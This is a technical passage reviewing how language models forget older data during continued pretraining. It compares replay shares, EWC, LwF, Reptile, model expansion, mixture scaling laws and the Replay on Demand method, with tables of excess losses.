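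A different penalty strength, λ, might have helped. Li and colleagues tuned each method on the first ten updates, because a developer cannot tune on future text. Values up to 100,000 made almost no difference, 10 million worked best, and 100 million raised the excess loss on the current month from 0.005 to 0.018. They tuned on the smaller budget, so another value might have suited the larger one. But the usable range is narrow, and a developer would have to find it before knowing how the stream will change.

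Replay was much easier to set. The next table gives the results for different replay shares on the smaller budget.

| Replay share | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| 10% | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| 70% | 0.022 | 0.052 |
| 90% | 0.022 | 0.066 |

Even 10 per cent replay beat EWC on both scores. It gave about two thirds of the largest improvement on older months from any replay share, and worsened the score on the current month by only 0.002 nats. Beyond 50 per cent, more replay mostly displaced new text. Li and colleagues also tried 50 per cent replay weighted towards recent months, which had an excess of 0.037 on older months and 0.038 on the current one. Replaying 30 per cent with equal weight for every earlier month was better on both.

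### Why LwF changed almost nothing

LwF's results match those of plain training to three decimal places in every column of the main table, even though each month of web pages in this stream resembles the next, which should have suited the method.

One likely reason is that Li and colleagues compared each month's model only with the previous month's, so the penalty never measured the total change since 2013. For small changes, the difference in predictions grows roughly with the square of the distance a parameter moves. If every update moved a parameter by one unit in the same direction, the penalty would be 1 at the end of each month and total 113 over the whole stream. Measured from the original model, the final penalty would be 113², or 12,769. A slow drift can therefore do considerable damage while every monthly penalty stays small. EWC's anchor also moved each month, which may have weakened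 EWC in the same way.

Li and colleagues tried LwF penalty weights from 0.1 to 10 and found that small ones made little difference and larger ones worsened every score, probably because the penalty also holds back new learning. These results are evidence against LwF with a monthly anchor and no old text, but they are much weaker evidence about output penalties on replayed text, which worked well when Jin and colleagues updated RoBERTa on research papers.

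### What the saving in compute means

Li and colleagues compared their best updated model with seven models, one trained from scratch about every two years, using the most recent of the seven at each date. The updated model was trained on half replayed data, with a peak learning rate that decayed across updates. It nearly matched the retrained models on older months and beat them on current ones, partly because a retrained model could be almost two years out of date.

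The seven models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times the 440 billion that the updated model used. Updating saves tokens by avoiding repeated training from scratch, so the saving depends on how often the developer would otherwise retrain. A developer who needed only one model, in July 2024, could have trained it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model used.

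The updated model had also trained on twice as many tokens as the last model in the series. When Li and colleagues trained both on 220 billion tokens, updating with half replay left an excess loss of 0.024 nats on older months and 0.042 on the current one. Updating therefore took less compute over the whole decade, but the model learned less from each token than one trained on all the months together.

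Retraining also kept a small lead on general benchmarks. The average score on 22 tasks was 50.6 for the final retrained model, 50.1 for half replay and 49.6 for plain training. The starting model from 2013 had already scored 48.5, so these tasks were not very sensitive to the following 11 years of data.

### Where replay helped and where it hurt

Average loss on web pages hides large differences between subjects, so Li and colleagues scored the models on dated text from several sources. These included accepted answers on the programming site StackOverflow and its mathematics counterpart, and the manuals of two libraries, NumPy and PyTorch. The table gives the excess loss on text older than each model's latest update, again for models with 3 billion parameters trained on 440 billion tokens.

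| Text | Plain | Decaying peak | EWC | Half replay | Half replay, decaying peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| PyTorch | −0.020 | 0.012 | 0.055 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| Mathematics | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.000 | −0.015 |
| NumPy | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged passages | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
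| Wikipedia, changed passages | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

Replay helped with mathematics and NumPy, where old pages remain useful. NumPy dates from 1995, and the early crawls contained a good deal about it. Without replay, the models got better at handling its manual until about 2016 and then gradually forgot it. The crawls from before 2016 were also the most useful for mathematics.

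PyTorch appeared in 2016, so replaying a page from 2014 uses training that could have gone to a page about PyTorch. Replay hurts performance even on the older PyTorch manuals, the earliest of which dates from 2021. It also worsened predictions of both old and new StackOverflow answers. Penalties and low learning rates had a similar drawback, since a model that must stay close to its earlier state learns a new library more slowly. Half replay with a decaying peak did best on older web pages in general but was the worst method in the table for PyTorch.

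No single replay share suits every subject in such a stream. Li and colleagues suggest about half as a compromise that avoids a poor result on any of them. A developer building a programming assistant, for example, might choose a different share and accept some forgetting of general web text in exchange for better predictions about new libraries.

### Facts that keep returning

Models retained facts from Wikipedia fairly well without replay. Li and colleagues compared successive copies of Wikipedia to separate changed passages from unchanged ones. They scored models only on proper nouns, which carry more of the facts than common words do. On unchanged passages, training without replay but with a decaying peak learning rate gave a lower excess loss than training with half replay and no decay in the peak.

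The models often predicted a month's Wikipedia passages best several years after training on that month's crawl, even without replay, partly because later crawls repeat many of the same facts. General web pages from 2014 also contain layouts, advertisements and topics that later pages do not repeat. A model can therefore become worse at predicting old pages without losing the facts in them.

Repetition seems to matter most for rare subjects. When Li and colleagues removed pages that recurred within a ten-month window, the excess loss of half replay with a decaying peak learning rate fell slightly on unchanged Wikipedia passages, from 0.007 to 0.002. On the NumPy manual it rose from 0.036 to 0.078, perhaps because the crawls already had few pages about NumPy.

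Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, found a similar effect in models that had already had far more pretraining. They updated six open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff, without using replay. In their main comparison, scores on questions about news from after the cutoff rose by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores on questions about earlier news rose by 0.027. The average over 13 general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of its starting value for every model.

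Only about 30 to 40 per cent of the web addresses in those crawls were new to Common Crawl. The rest had been crawled before, and some of those pages were unchanged, so the new text contained a good deal of old material. Öncel and colleagues believe that this implicit replay prevented a net loss of older facts. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on the new addresses alone.

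The averages also hide many lost answers. After the update, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave correct answers to 26.0 per cent of the true-or-false questions on earlier news that it had previously got wrong, and wrong answers to 9.3 per cent that it had got right. Some of these changes must be due to guessing. On multiple-choice questions about earlier news, two of the six models became less accurate. Across all runs, those that gained more correct answers generally also lost more, with about 0.6 extra losses for each extra gain.

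Öncel and colleagues conclude that severe forgetting is a problem of streams with no overlap, whereas Li and colleagues call replay essential. The two teams measured different things. Öncel's team updated the model once and tested it on facts, many of which recur in later pages, while Li's team made 113 updates and measured how well the model predicted every word on old pages.

### Five languages in sequence

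A new language offers much less of this natural repetition. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes and colleagues trained Llama-style models of roughly 99 million, 560 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. They extended the sequence to Arabic and Japanese for the 1-billion-parameter model.

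Abbes and colleagues compared replay shares of 0, 25 and 50 per cent. They kept all the new text and added the replayed text to it, which raised the computation by a third at 25 per cent and doubled it at 50 per cent. Li and colleagues instead kept the total number of tokens fixed.

The table gives the loss on English after the German stage, with the rise since the end of the English stage in brackets. "Reptile" is a further technique, explained below.

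| Model size | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay | 25% replay and Reptile | 50% replay and Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 4.70 (+1.10) | 4.03 (+0.83) | 3.60 (+0.60) | 3.98 (+0.88) | 3.55 (+0.75) |
| 560 million | 4.20 (+0.90) | 3.53 (+0.63) | 3.12 (+0.57) | 3.38 (+0.68) | 2.90 (+0.55) |
| 1 billion | 3.70 (+0.70) | 2.78 (+0.28) | 2.50 (+0.20) | 2.62 (+0.07) | 2.50 (+0.30) |
| 6 billion | 2.00 (+0.10) | 1.30 (+0.10) | 1.17 (+0.07) | 1.11 (+0.16) | 1.05 (+0.15) |

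More replay led to a lower final loss at every model size, but much of that advantage existed before training on a second language began. At the end of the English stage, the largest model had a loss of 1.90 without replay and 1.20 with 25 per cent replay. The replay buffer held only English text during that stage, so replay could only repeat it. An extra third of training on repeated text would not normally reduce the loss by 0.70 nats, so the runs may have differed in some other way.

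The rises in brackets measure forgetting more fairly than the final losses do, and they show that replay clearly helped the three smaller models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, for instance, a 25 per cent share of replay reduced the rise by 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, English loss rose only slightly with or without replay. Replay still looks useful for a change of language, but the evidence from these experiments at 6 billion parameters is weaker than the final losses suggest.

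### Meta-experience replay

Abbes and colleagues also combined replay with Reptile, a method meant to make training on one batch improve predictions on others. The combination, called meta-experience replay, saves a copy of the parameters and then trains normally for 500 batches, each containing new and replayed text. It then moves the saved parameters a tenth of the way towards the newly trained ones and continues training from there. A parameter that was 1.00 in the saved copy and reached 1.50 after 500 batches would restart at 1.05.

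The reasoning starts from the dot product of two gradients, as A-GEM does. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients on two batches and β the learning rate. A small gradient step on the first batch lowers the second batch's loss by about β(g₁ · g₂), or raises it if the dot product is negative.

An earlier theoretical result shows that Reptile approximately minimises, for two batches,

L(B₁) + L(B₂) − β(g₁ · g₂)

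The last term favours parameters at which the two gradients agree. A-GEM corrects a harmful step when one occurs, whereas Reptile is meant to lead the model to parameters where the gradients conflict less often. Reptile adds negligible computation because it takes only a simple average once every 500 batches.

With 25 per cent replay, Reptile reduced the final English loss at all four sizes, by between 0.05 and 0.19 nats. Most of this gain was again present before French training began, and in three of the four models the English loss then rose slightly more with Reptile than without it. All four models predicted French better with Reptile straight after the French stage, but three of them predicted German slightly worse with it straight after the German stage.

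In the sequence of five languages, the 1-billion-parameter model with 50 per cent replay and Reptile had negative average forgetting, meaning that its losses on earlier languages fell overall as it learned later ones. Most of the other methods forgot more with five languages than with three. This makes meta-experience replay a promising addition to replay, particularly because it adds so little overhead. But the published results include losses and benchmark scores but no gradient measurements, so the benefit could also come from the averaging, which smooths out noise from individual batches.

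### Replay or a larger model

Replay and larger models draw on the same compute budget, since a model with twice as many parameters needs about twice as much computation per token. Training the 560-million-parameter model with 50 per cent replay takes nearly the same computation as training the 1-billion-parameter model without it. The smaller model finished with lower losses on English (3.12 against 3.70) and French (1.42 against 1.80), but a higher loss on German (2.34 against 2.00). It also needs about half as much computation to run after training.

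To generalise this comparison, Abbes and colleagues fitted curves relating loss to computation per token. They concluded that replaying 25 per cent is a better use of compute than enlarging the model, but that raising the share from 25 to 50 per cent is a worse one. The diminishing returns agree with the web-page experiments, in which small shares brought most of the benefit. The exact share at which a larger model becomes the better choice is much less certain, because each curve is fitted to only four model sizes and the large differences at the end of the English stage affect every curve.

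### A separate model for each period

Abbes and colleagues left out methods that expand the model because others had already studied them and their benefits seemed largely independent of replay. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test of expansion over a long period in *TiMoE*. They divided 100 billion tokens of web text from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year periods and trained a separate 480-million-parameter model on each. To answer a question about a given year, the system averages the next-token probabilities of the models trained on the period containing that year and on earlier periods. A small router can learn how much weight to give each model.

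Training on a later period cannot damage an earlier model, because the earlier model stays frozen. However, general performance was weaker. Across eight benchmarks, the six models with a learned router averaged 49.6 per cent, compared with 52.5 for a single model of the same size trained on all the text. Taking the best of the six on each benchmark gave 49.5 per cent, so combining them added almost nothing. Each model had started from random weights and trained on between 9 and 25 billion tokens, without using what the others had learned. Progressive networks have sideways connections so that new networks can reuse what earlier ones learned.

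Dates helped on about 10,000 questions whose correct answer depends on the year, where the combined system scored about 3 points higher than ordinary 3-billion-parameter models given the year in the prompt. The date served as a task label that switched off models trained on later data. This would help with a question about Ronaldo's club in 2019, but a question about his current club would still activate all six models, including those trained before his transfers. Faro and colleagues did not compare their system with replay or a penalty.

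*Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026) compares expansion with replay over successive knowledge updates. Its expansion method adds two LoRA modules to a frozen model, a slow one of rank 64 and a fast one of rank 8, and consolidates them periodically. The replay method also trains a LoRA module. When that module had rank 8, the two-module system retained more and appeared to need fewer resources. Replay's retention improved as its rank rose, levelling off near 64. At a high enough rank, replay overtook the two-module system on both retention and the stability of unchanged facts. The size of the gap also depended on when the systems were tested, because each consolidation shifted the two-module system's scores. A comparison at one date and one rank could therefore have favoured either family.

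## How much old text to replay, and which

In the long streams, a replay share of about half worked well for monthly web pages, and about a quarter worked well for a change of language. Suitable shares in other experiments have ranged from 1 to 70 per cent. The share needed depends mainly on how much the new text differs from the old, how long the update lasts and how much forgetting the developer will accept.

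### Shares from 1 to 50 per cent

Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on the Pile, then updated them on newer English text or on German text, varying the share of replayed text. They kept the total at 300 billion tokens for the English update and 200 billion for the German one, so replayed text displaced new text. In every run they re-warmed the learning rate to its original peak. The table gives the results for the 405-million-parameter model, in nats.

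| Replay share | Rise in Pile loss, English update | Loss on new English text | Rise in Pile loss, German update | Loss on German text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 2.50 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 2.50 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 2.51 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 2.51 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | −0.01 | 2.54 | 0.07 | 1.22 |

In the German update, the first 1 per cent of replay removed about half of the forgetting and reduced learning by 0.01 nats. Doubling the share of old text from 25 to 50 per cent removed only another 0.09 nats of forgetting and reduced learning by 0.06. The English update needed much less old text. A 5 per cent share also worked for the model with about 10 billion parameters, cutting the rise in Pile loss from 0.23 to 0.04 without worsening the loss on the new text.

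With 25 per cent replay, the updated model's average loss on the Pile and German was 1.75, the same as for a model retrained from scratch on both corpora. The update used 200 billion tokens and the retraining used 500 billion. The updated model had a lower loss on German (1.16 against 1.25) but a higher loss on the Pile (2.33 against 2.26).

Some of this replay was repairing damage caused by re-warming, so a lower peak learning rate might have needed less old text.

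### Laws for choosing a mixture

Testing every share at full scale is expensive, so two teams in 2024 tried to predict the best one from smaller runs.

In *CMR Scaling Law*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) defined the critical mixture ratio as the largest share of new text that lowers loss on the new domain without leaving loss on general text higher than before the update, within a small tolerance. They trained models on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code, then updated them on 20 billion tokens of financial and general text. The critical ratio was 29.8 per cent for a model with 460 million parameters and 34.9 per cent for one with 940 million, which leaves about 70 and 65 per cent of the mixture for replay.

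These shares are much larger than 1 or 5 per cent because the criterion allows almost no forgetting. By the same standard, even 50 per cent replay would have been too little for Ibrahim and colleagues' German update. The smaller model needed only 63 per cent for academic papers, which were more common than financial text in the original corpus.

For the general text in this experiment, Gu and colleagues had set aside 20 billion tokens that the models had not trained on. This text could therefore teach the models something new as well as preserve what they knew, which makes it easier for the general loss to return to its starting value. A developer who replays documents from the original training run may get less benefit from each one.

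Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, instead fitted a formula for the loss at any mixture:

L = E + A/N^α + B·r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the predicted loss on either general or domain text, and r is that type's share of the training text. The formula is fitted separately for each type, and the remaining letters are constants estimated from the data. The last term falls steeply as r rises from zero and then flattens, which matches the diminishing returns in the table above.

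They fitted the law to Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, using nine mixtures in each of six domains. It also predicted the general loss of a 7-billion-parameter model at a 20 per cent share of general text. A developer can use the two fits to find the mixture from which a model learns most while its general loss stays within a given limit. Both laws predict only average losses, which can hide worse performance on a rare language.

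### A law for forgetting, with an example

Many developers have only a small collection of new text and train on it repeatedly. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied this case in 1,500 runs. They used five model sizes from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, 12 domains, between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new text, and replay shares from 0 to 5 per cent. They stopped each run when the loss on held-out new text was lowest. Their law for the rise in the old loss is

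rise = A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

where D is the number of distinct new tokens, p is the replay share and N is again the number of parameters. More new text means more forgetting, because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit. Replay acts as if it made the model larger by a factor of 1 + Bp.

For court opinions, the fitted values are A = 596, B = 263, α = 0.78, β = 0.36 and E = 0.06. For a model with 334 million parameters trained on 30 million tokens of opinions, D^β is about 492 and N^α is about 4.45 million. Without replay, the first term is therefore 596 × 492 / 4,450,000, or 0.066. With 1 per cent replay, 1 + Bp is 3.63, and the first term is divided by 3.63^0.78, or 2.73, which reduces it to 0.024. Adding E gives a rise of 0.126 nats without replay and 0.084 with it. The next table repeats the calculation for computer code and for a set of generated mathematics problems.

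| New text | No replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.068 |
| Computer code | 0.208 | 0.079 | 0.061 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.434 | 0.073 | 0.064 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1 per cent old text in the training mix is enough to prevent forgetting. That fits the mathematics problems well, since they are very unlike web text and cause severe forgetting without replay. For court opinions, the formula predicts that this amount reduces forgetting by only a third.

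Most of what remains is the constant E, which no amount of replay removes. They attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a hundredth of its peak rate, but fine-tuning used a constant thirtieth of that peak, which undid some of the benefit of the final decay. Lowering the rate at the end of the update might therefore recover more than raising the replay share from 1 to 5 per cent.

The law's average error is 0.49 per cent of the total loss, or about 0.015 nats on a loss of 3 nats. That is roughly the predicted difference between 1 and 5 per cent replay on court opinions, so the law is more reliable as evidence that some replay helps than as a way to choose between two small shares of replay.

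The short runs also explain why so little old text was enough. In one example, loss was lowest after about 1,800 steps, when a 1 per cent share had supplied only 600,000 old tokens. In Ibrahim and colleagues' German update, a 1 per cent share was 2 billion tokens, and it prevented only half of the forgetting. The 1 per cent rule therefore applies to brief training on a small dataset, not to a long update. Even in the short runs, a small stock of old text could run out. When the smallest model trained for longer on repeated old passages, it began to overfit them and its loss on old text rose.

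Replay during fine-tuning cannot make up for leaving a domain out of pretraining. When a 1-billion-parameter model first trains on a collection of symbolic music during fine-tuning, replay shares of 10 and 20 per cent slow its overfitting. But it still ends with a higher loss on held-out music than a model that had the same music mixed into its pretraining as a small fraction of the text. The early mixture also reduces the forgetting of general text during fine-tuning, since the model has less left to learn. However, only the company that pretrains a model can add text this early, and the text must already exist, so the method does not help with later news.

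### Replay on Demand

With a fixed share, the model replays as much old text at the first step of an update, when it has forgotten nothing, as at the last. It also replays every kind of old text in proportion, including kinds it is in no danger of forgetting. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's losses to determine how much old text to replay and which.

The method needs two reference models. One is the original model, before the update. The other is a specialist, made by training the original on the new corpus alone until its loss stops falling. The specialist forgets a great deal, but this does not matter because the method uses it only to estimate how well a model could learn each new passage. Before the update, the program computes and stores the original model's loss on each old passage and the specialist's loss on each new one.

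At each step of the update, the program then does the following:

1. It draws 2,048 candidate passages, about half of them old and half new.
2. The current model computes its loss on each candidate, without training on it.
3. The program subtracts the stored reference loss to get an excess loss.
4. It ranks all the candidates together and trains on the 1,024 with the highest excess, using the ordinary next-token loss.

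For a new passage, the excess loss measures how much the model has left to learn. For an old one, it measures how much the model has forgotten. Suppose four candidates compete for two places, with these invented losses:

| Candidate | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ruling on patents | 1.40 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Yes |
| New ruling on tenancy | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.05 | No |
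| Old page of algebra | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Old football report | 1.31 | 1.30 | 0.01 | No |

The model has nearly learned the tenancy ruling and still predicts the football report well, so neither is included in the batch. At the start of the update, every old passage has an excess of zero, and the batch is almost entirely new text. The share of old text grows as the model begins to forget old passages and learns the new ones. By the end of training, old text made up between 19 and 32 per cent of the batch.

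When a model replays its own training text and its parameters have changed only slightly, its average excess loss on old text is approximately the penalty EWC would impose with the full Fisher matrix. Replay on Demand measures this excess loss directly and changes the training data in response, whereas EWC estimates it in advance and penalises changes to the parameters.

Ranking the candidates together also gives one nat of forgetting the same weight as one nat of learning. Bayes' rule would weight the two by the quantity of text, and Thede and colleagues calculate that retention would then count about 4,000 times as much as learning in their main experiments. Equal weighting is a convenient default, and a developer with different priorities would have to change it.

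### What it gains over a fixed share

In the main tests, the team updated Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an open-weight 12-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, on about 12 billion tokens of legal or German text. Nvidia has released pretraining data for this model, so the team could replay text from the original corpus. The task column gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, across tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages.

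| New text | Method | Replay share | Loss on new text | Rise in old loss | Fall on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | No replay | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Legal | Fixed share | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Legal | Fixed share | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Legal | Fixed share | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Legal | Replay on Demand | 21% | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| German | No replay | 0% | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
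| German | Fixed share | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| German | Fixed share | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| German | Replay on Demand | 24% | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |

On legal text, forgetting was 0.071 nats with Replay on Demand and 0.125 with a fixed share of 10 per cent, a reduction of 43 per cent. But Replay on Demand replayed twice as much old text. Compared with a fixed share of 20 per cent, where forgetting was 0.082 nats, the reduction was 13 per cent. The German result is more impressive, because the method retained about as much as a fixed share of 32 per cent and learned German better while replaying an average of 24 per cent, a share nobody had chosen in advance. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

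In the German update, the model trained without replay forgot some kinds of web text far more than others. Replay on Demand sampled the most vulnerable kinds up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the old corpus would predict, and sampled well-retained text, such as mathematics textbooks, less often. Fixed replay reduced forgetting for every kind of text, but much the same kinds were still forgotten most.

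With the replay share held constant, selecting old passages by excess loss gave about the same results as selecting them at random. Selecting new passages by excess loss improved learning. Forgetting fell substantially only when old and new passages competed for the same places, even though the average replay share was unchanged. The timing of replay therefore seems to account for much of the gain.

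The two measures of forgetting do not always agree. Thede and colleagues also averaged the weights of the original model (40 per cent) and the legal specialist (60 per cent). The old loss rose by 0.256 nats, more than three times as much as with Replay on Demand, but task accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. The merged model had learned less law, with a loss of 1.013, but a developer who cared mainly about the tasks might still have preferred it.

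### The cost of scoring

All the methods in the table trained on the same number of tokens, but they used different amounts of computation. Replay on Demand scores two passages for every one it trains on. Scoring a passage takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so this adds roughly two thirds to the computation for the update. The specialist needs a full training run of its own, which brings the total to about 2.7 times the computation of plain continued training, not counting the stored reference losses.

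Someone with that budget could try two fixed shares and keep the better one, or train for longer on a mixture with more old text. Thede and colleagues ran the second option as a reference, with a fixed share of 50 per cent and twice the tokens. The legal loss was 0.976 and forgetting was 0.057 nats, so the model both learned and forgot slightly less than with Replay on Demand. The two methods are much closer at similar compute than in the main comparison.

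Smaller models can do much of the scoring for larger ones. A 4-billion-parameter specialist worked as well for a 9-billion-parameter model as a 9-billion-parameter specialist did. The team also trained a 35-billion-parameter model on the sequence of batches selected during a 4-billion-parameter model's German update. The larger model forgot 0.024 nats, against 0.027 with a fixed replay share of 32 per cent, and learned German equally well. It lost 5.0 points on tasks, against 4.4 with the fixed share. Using a smaller model reduces the compute needed for scoring, but in that test the selected batches were not clearly better than a well-chosen fixed share.

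### When the original corpus is unavailable

The developers of the Qwen3.5 models have not published their pretraining data, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's corpus instead. Replay on Demand still did well when forgetting was measured by the loss on that corpus. In the German update of the 9-billion-parameter model, forgetting was 0.028 nats with Replay on Demand and 0.035 with a fixed replay share of 17 per cent. But task accuracy fell by 6.1 points with Replay on Demand and by 5.2 with the fixed share. In the 4-billion-parameter model, Replay on Demand also led to less forgetting by this measure but a larger drop in accuracy.

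The excess loss is a less reliable signal here because Qwen had not fully learned the substitute text. It can lower its loss on those passages by learning them, which hides damage to abilities it acquired from its own corpus. The gap was widest in reasoning and mathematics. Scoring old passages by the KL divergence from the original model would avoid the masking problem, since any departure from the old predictions would count as forgetting. Thede and colleagues discuss this but did not test it, because it requires the old model's full predictions at every token. The Verilog experiment, in which a KL penalty made substitute text safe to replay, suggests it is worth trying.

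### Scheduled replay and selected new text

Other methods from 2026 schedule replay without ranking old and new passages against each other. *When to Review* applies spaced repetition (reviewing material at intervals) to continual pretraining. *FOREVER* bases its replay on a forgetting curve, which describes how memory fades with time. Thede and colleagues class both as separate replay mechanisms, unlike their own method, which ranks old and new passages together.

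Zhao and colleagues use Fisher information to choose the new documents rather than the old text. They had observed that ordinary continued training reduced the Fisher information of the parameters that mattered most to the original model and left the unimportant ones largely unchanged.

It is not obvious why this selection method should protect old knowledge. It favours documents whose gradients differ from one another, even in the important parameters, so it can select a document that would move those parameters in a new direction. Comparing its selection with an equally small and varied set chosen without Fisher information would show whether that information helps.

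### Recipes of released models

Developers of released models have used larger shares of replay than the 1 per cent rule suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two examples from 2024. The developers of Zamba used 60 per cent replay in a final phase of 50 billion tokens, while re-warming and then lowering the learning rate. DeepSeek's developers continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens to improve its programming, with 30 per cent replay, or about 1.8 trillion old tokens. They did not need to re-warm the learning rate because they started from a checkpoint saved before it had decayed. The resulting model was much better at code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

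Neither recipe, as Ibrahim and colleagues describe it, includes a parameter penalty or added modules. The duplicated blocks in *LLaMA Pro* show that a released model can use parameter expansion. *Thomson* started from a Qwen3.5 model, so any old text mixed into its training would probably have been a substitute for Qwen3.5's original training data.

Such recipes show that a combination of choices produced a usable model, but not how much the replay contributed. Zamba's final phase also used high-quality text and a falling learning rate, either of which could have improved the model without replay. Measuring the effect of a 60 per cent share would require a second run with the same new text, schedule and compute but a different share, and few developers would pay for one at full scale. The absence of EWC from a recipe doesn't show that it failed either, since the developers may never have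 tried it. Smaller trials could supply some of the evidence on replay, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that the differences between replay shares appear very early in training. A developer can therefore compare several shares on a small part of the token budget before committing to one.
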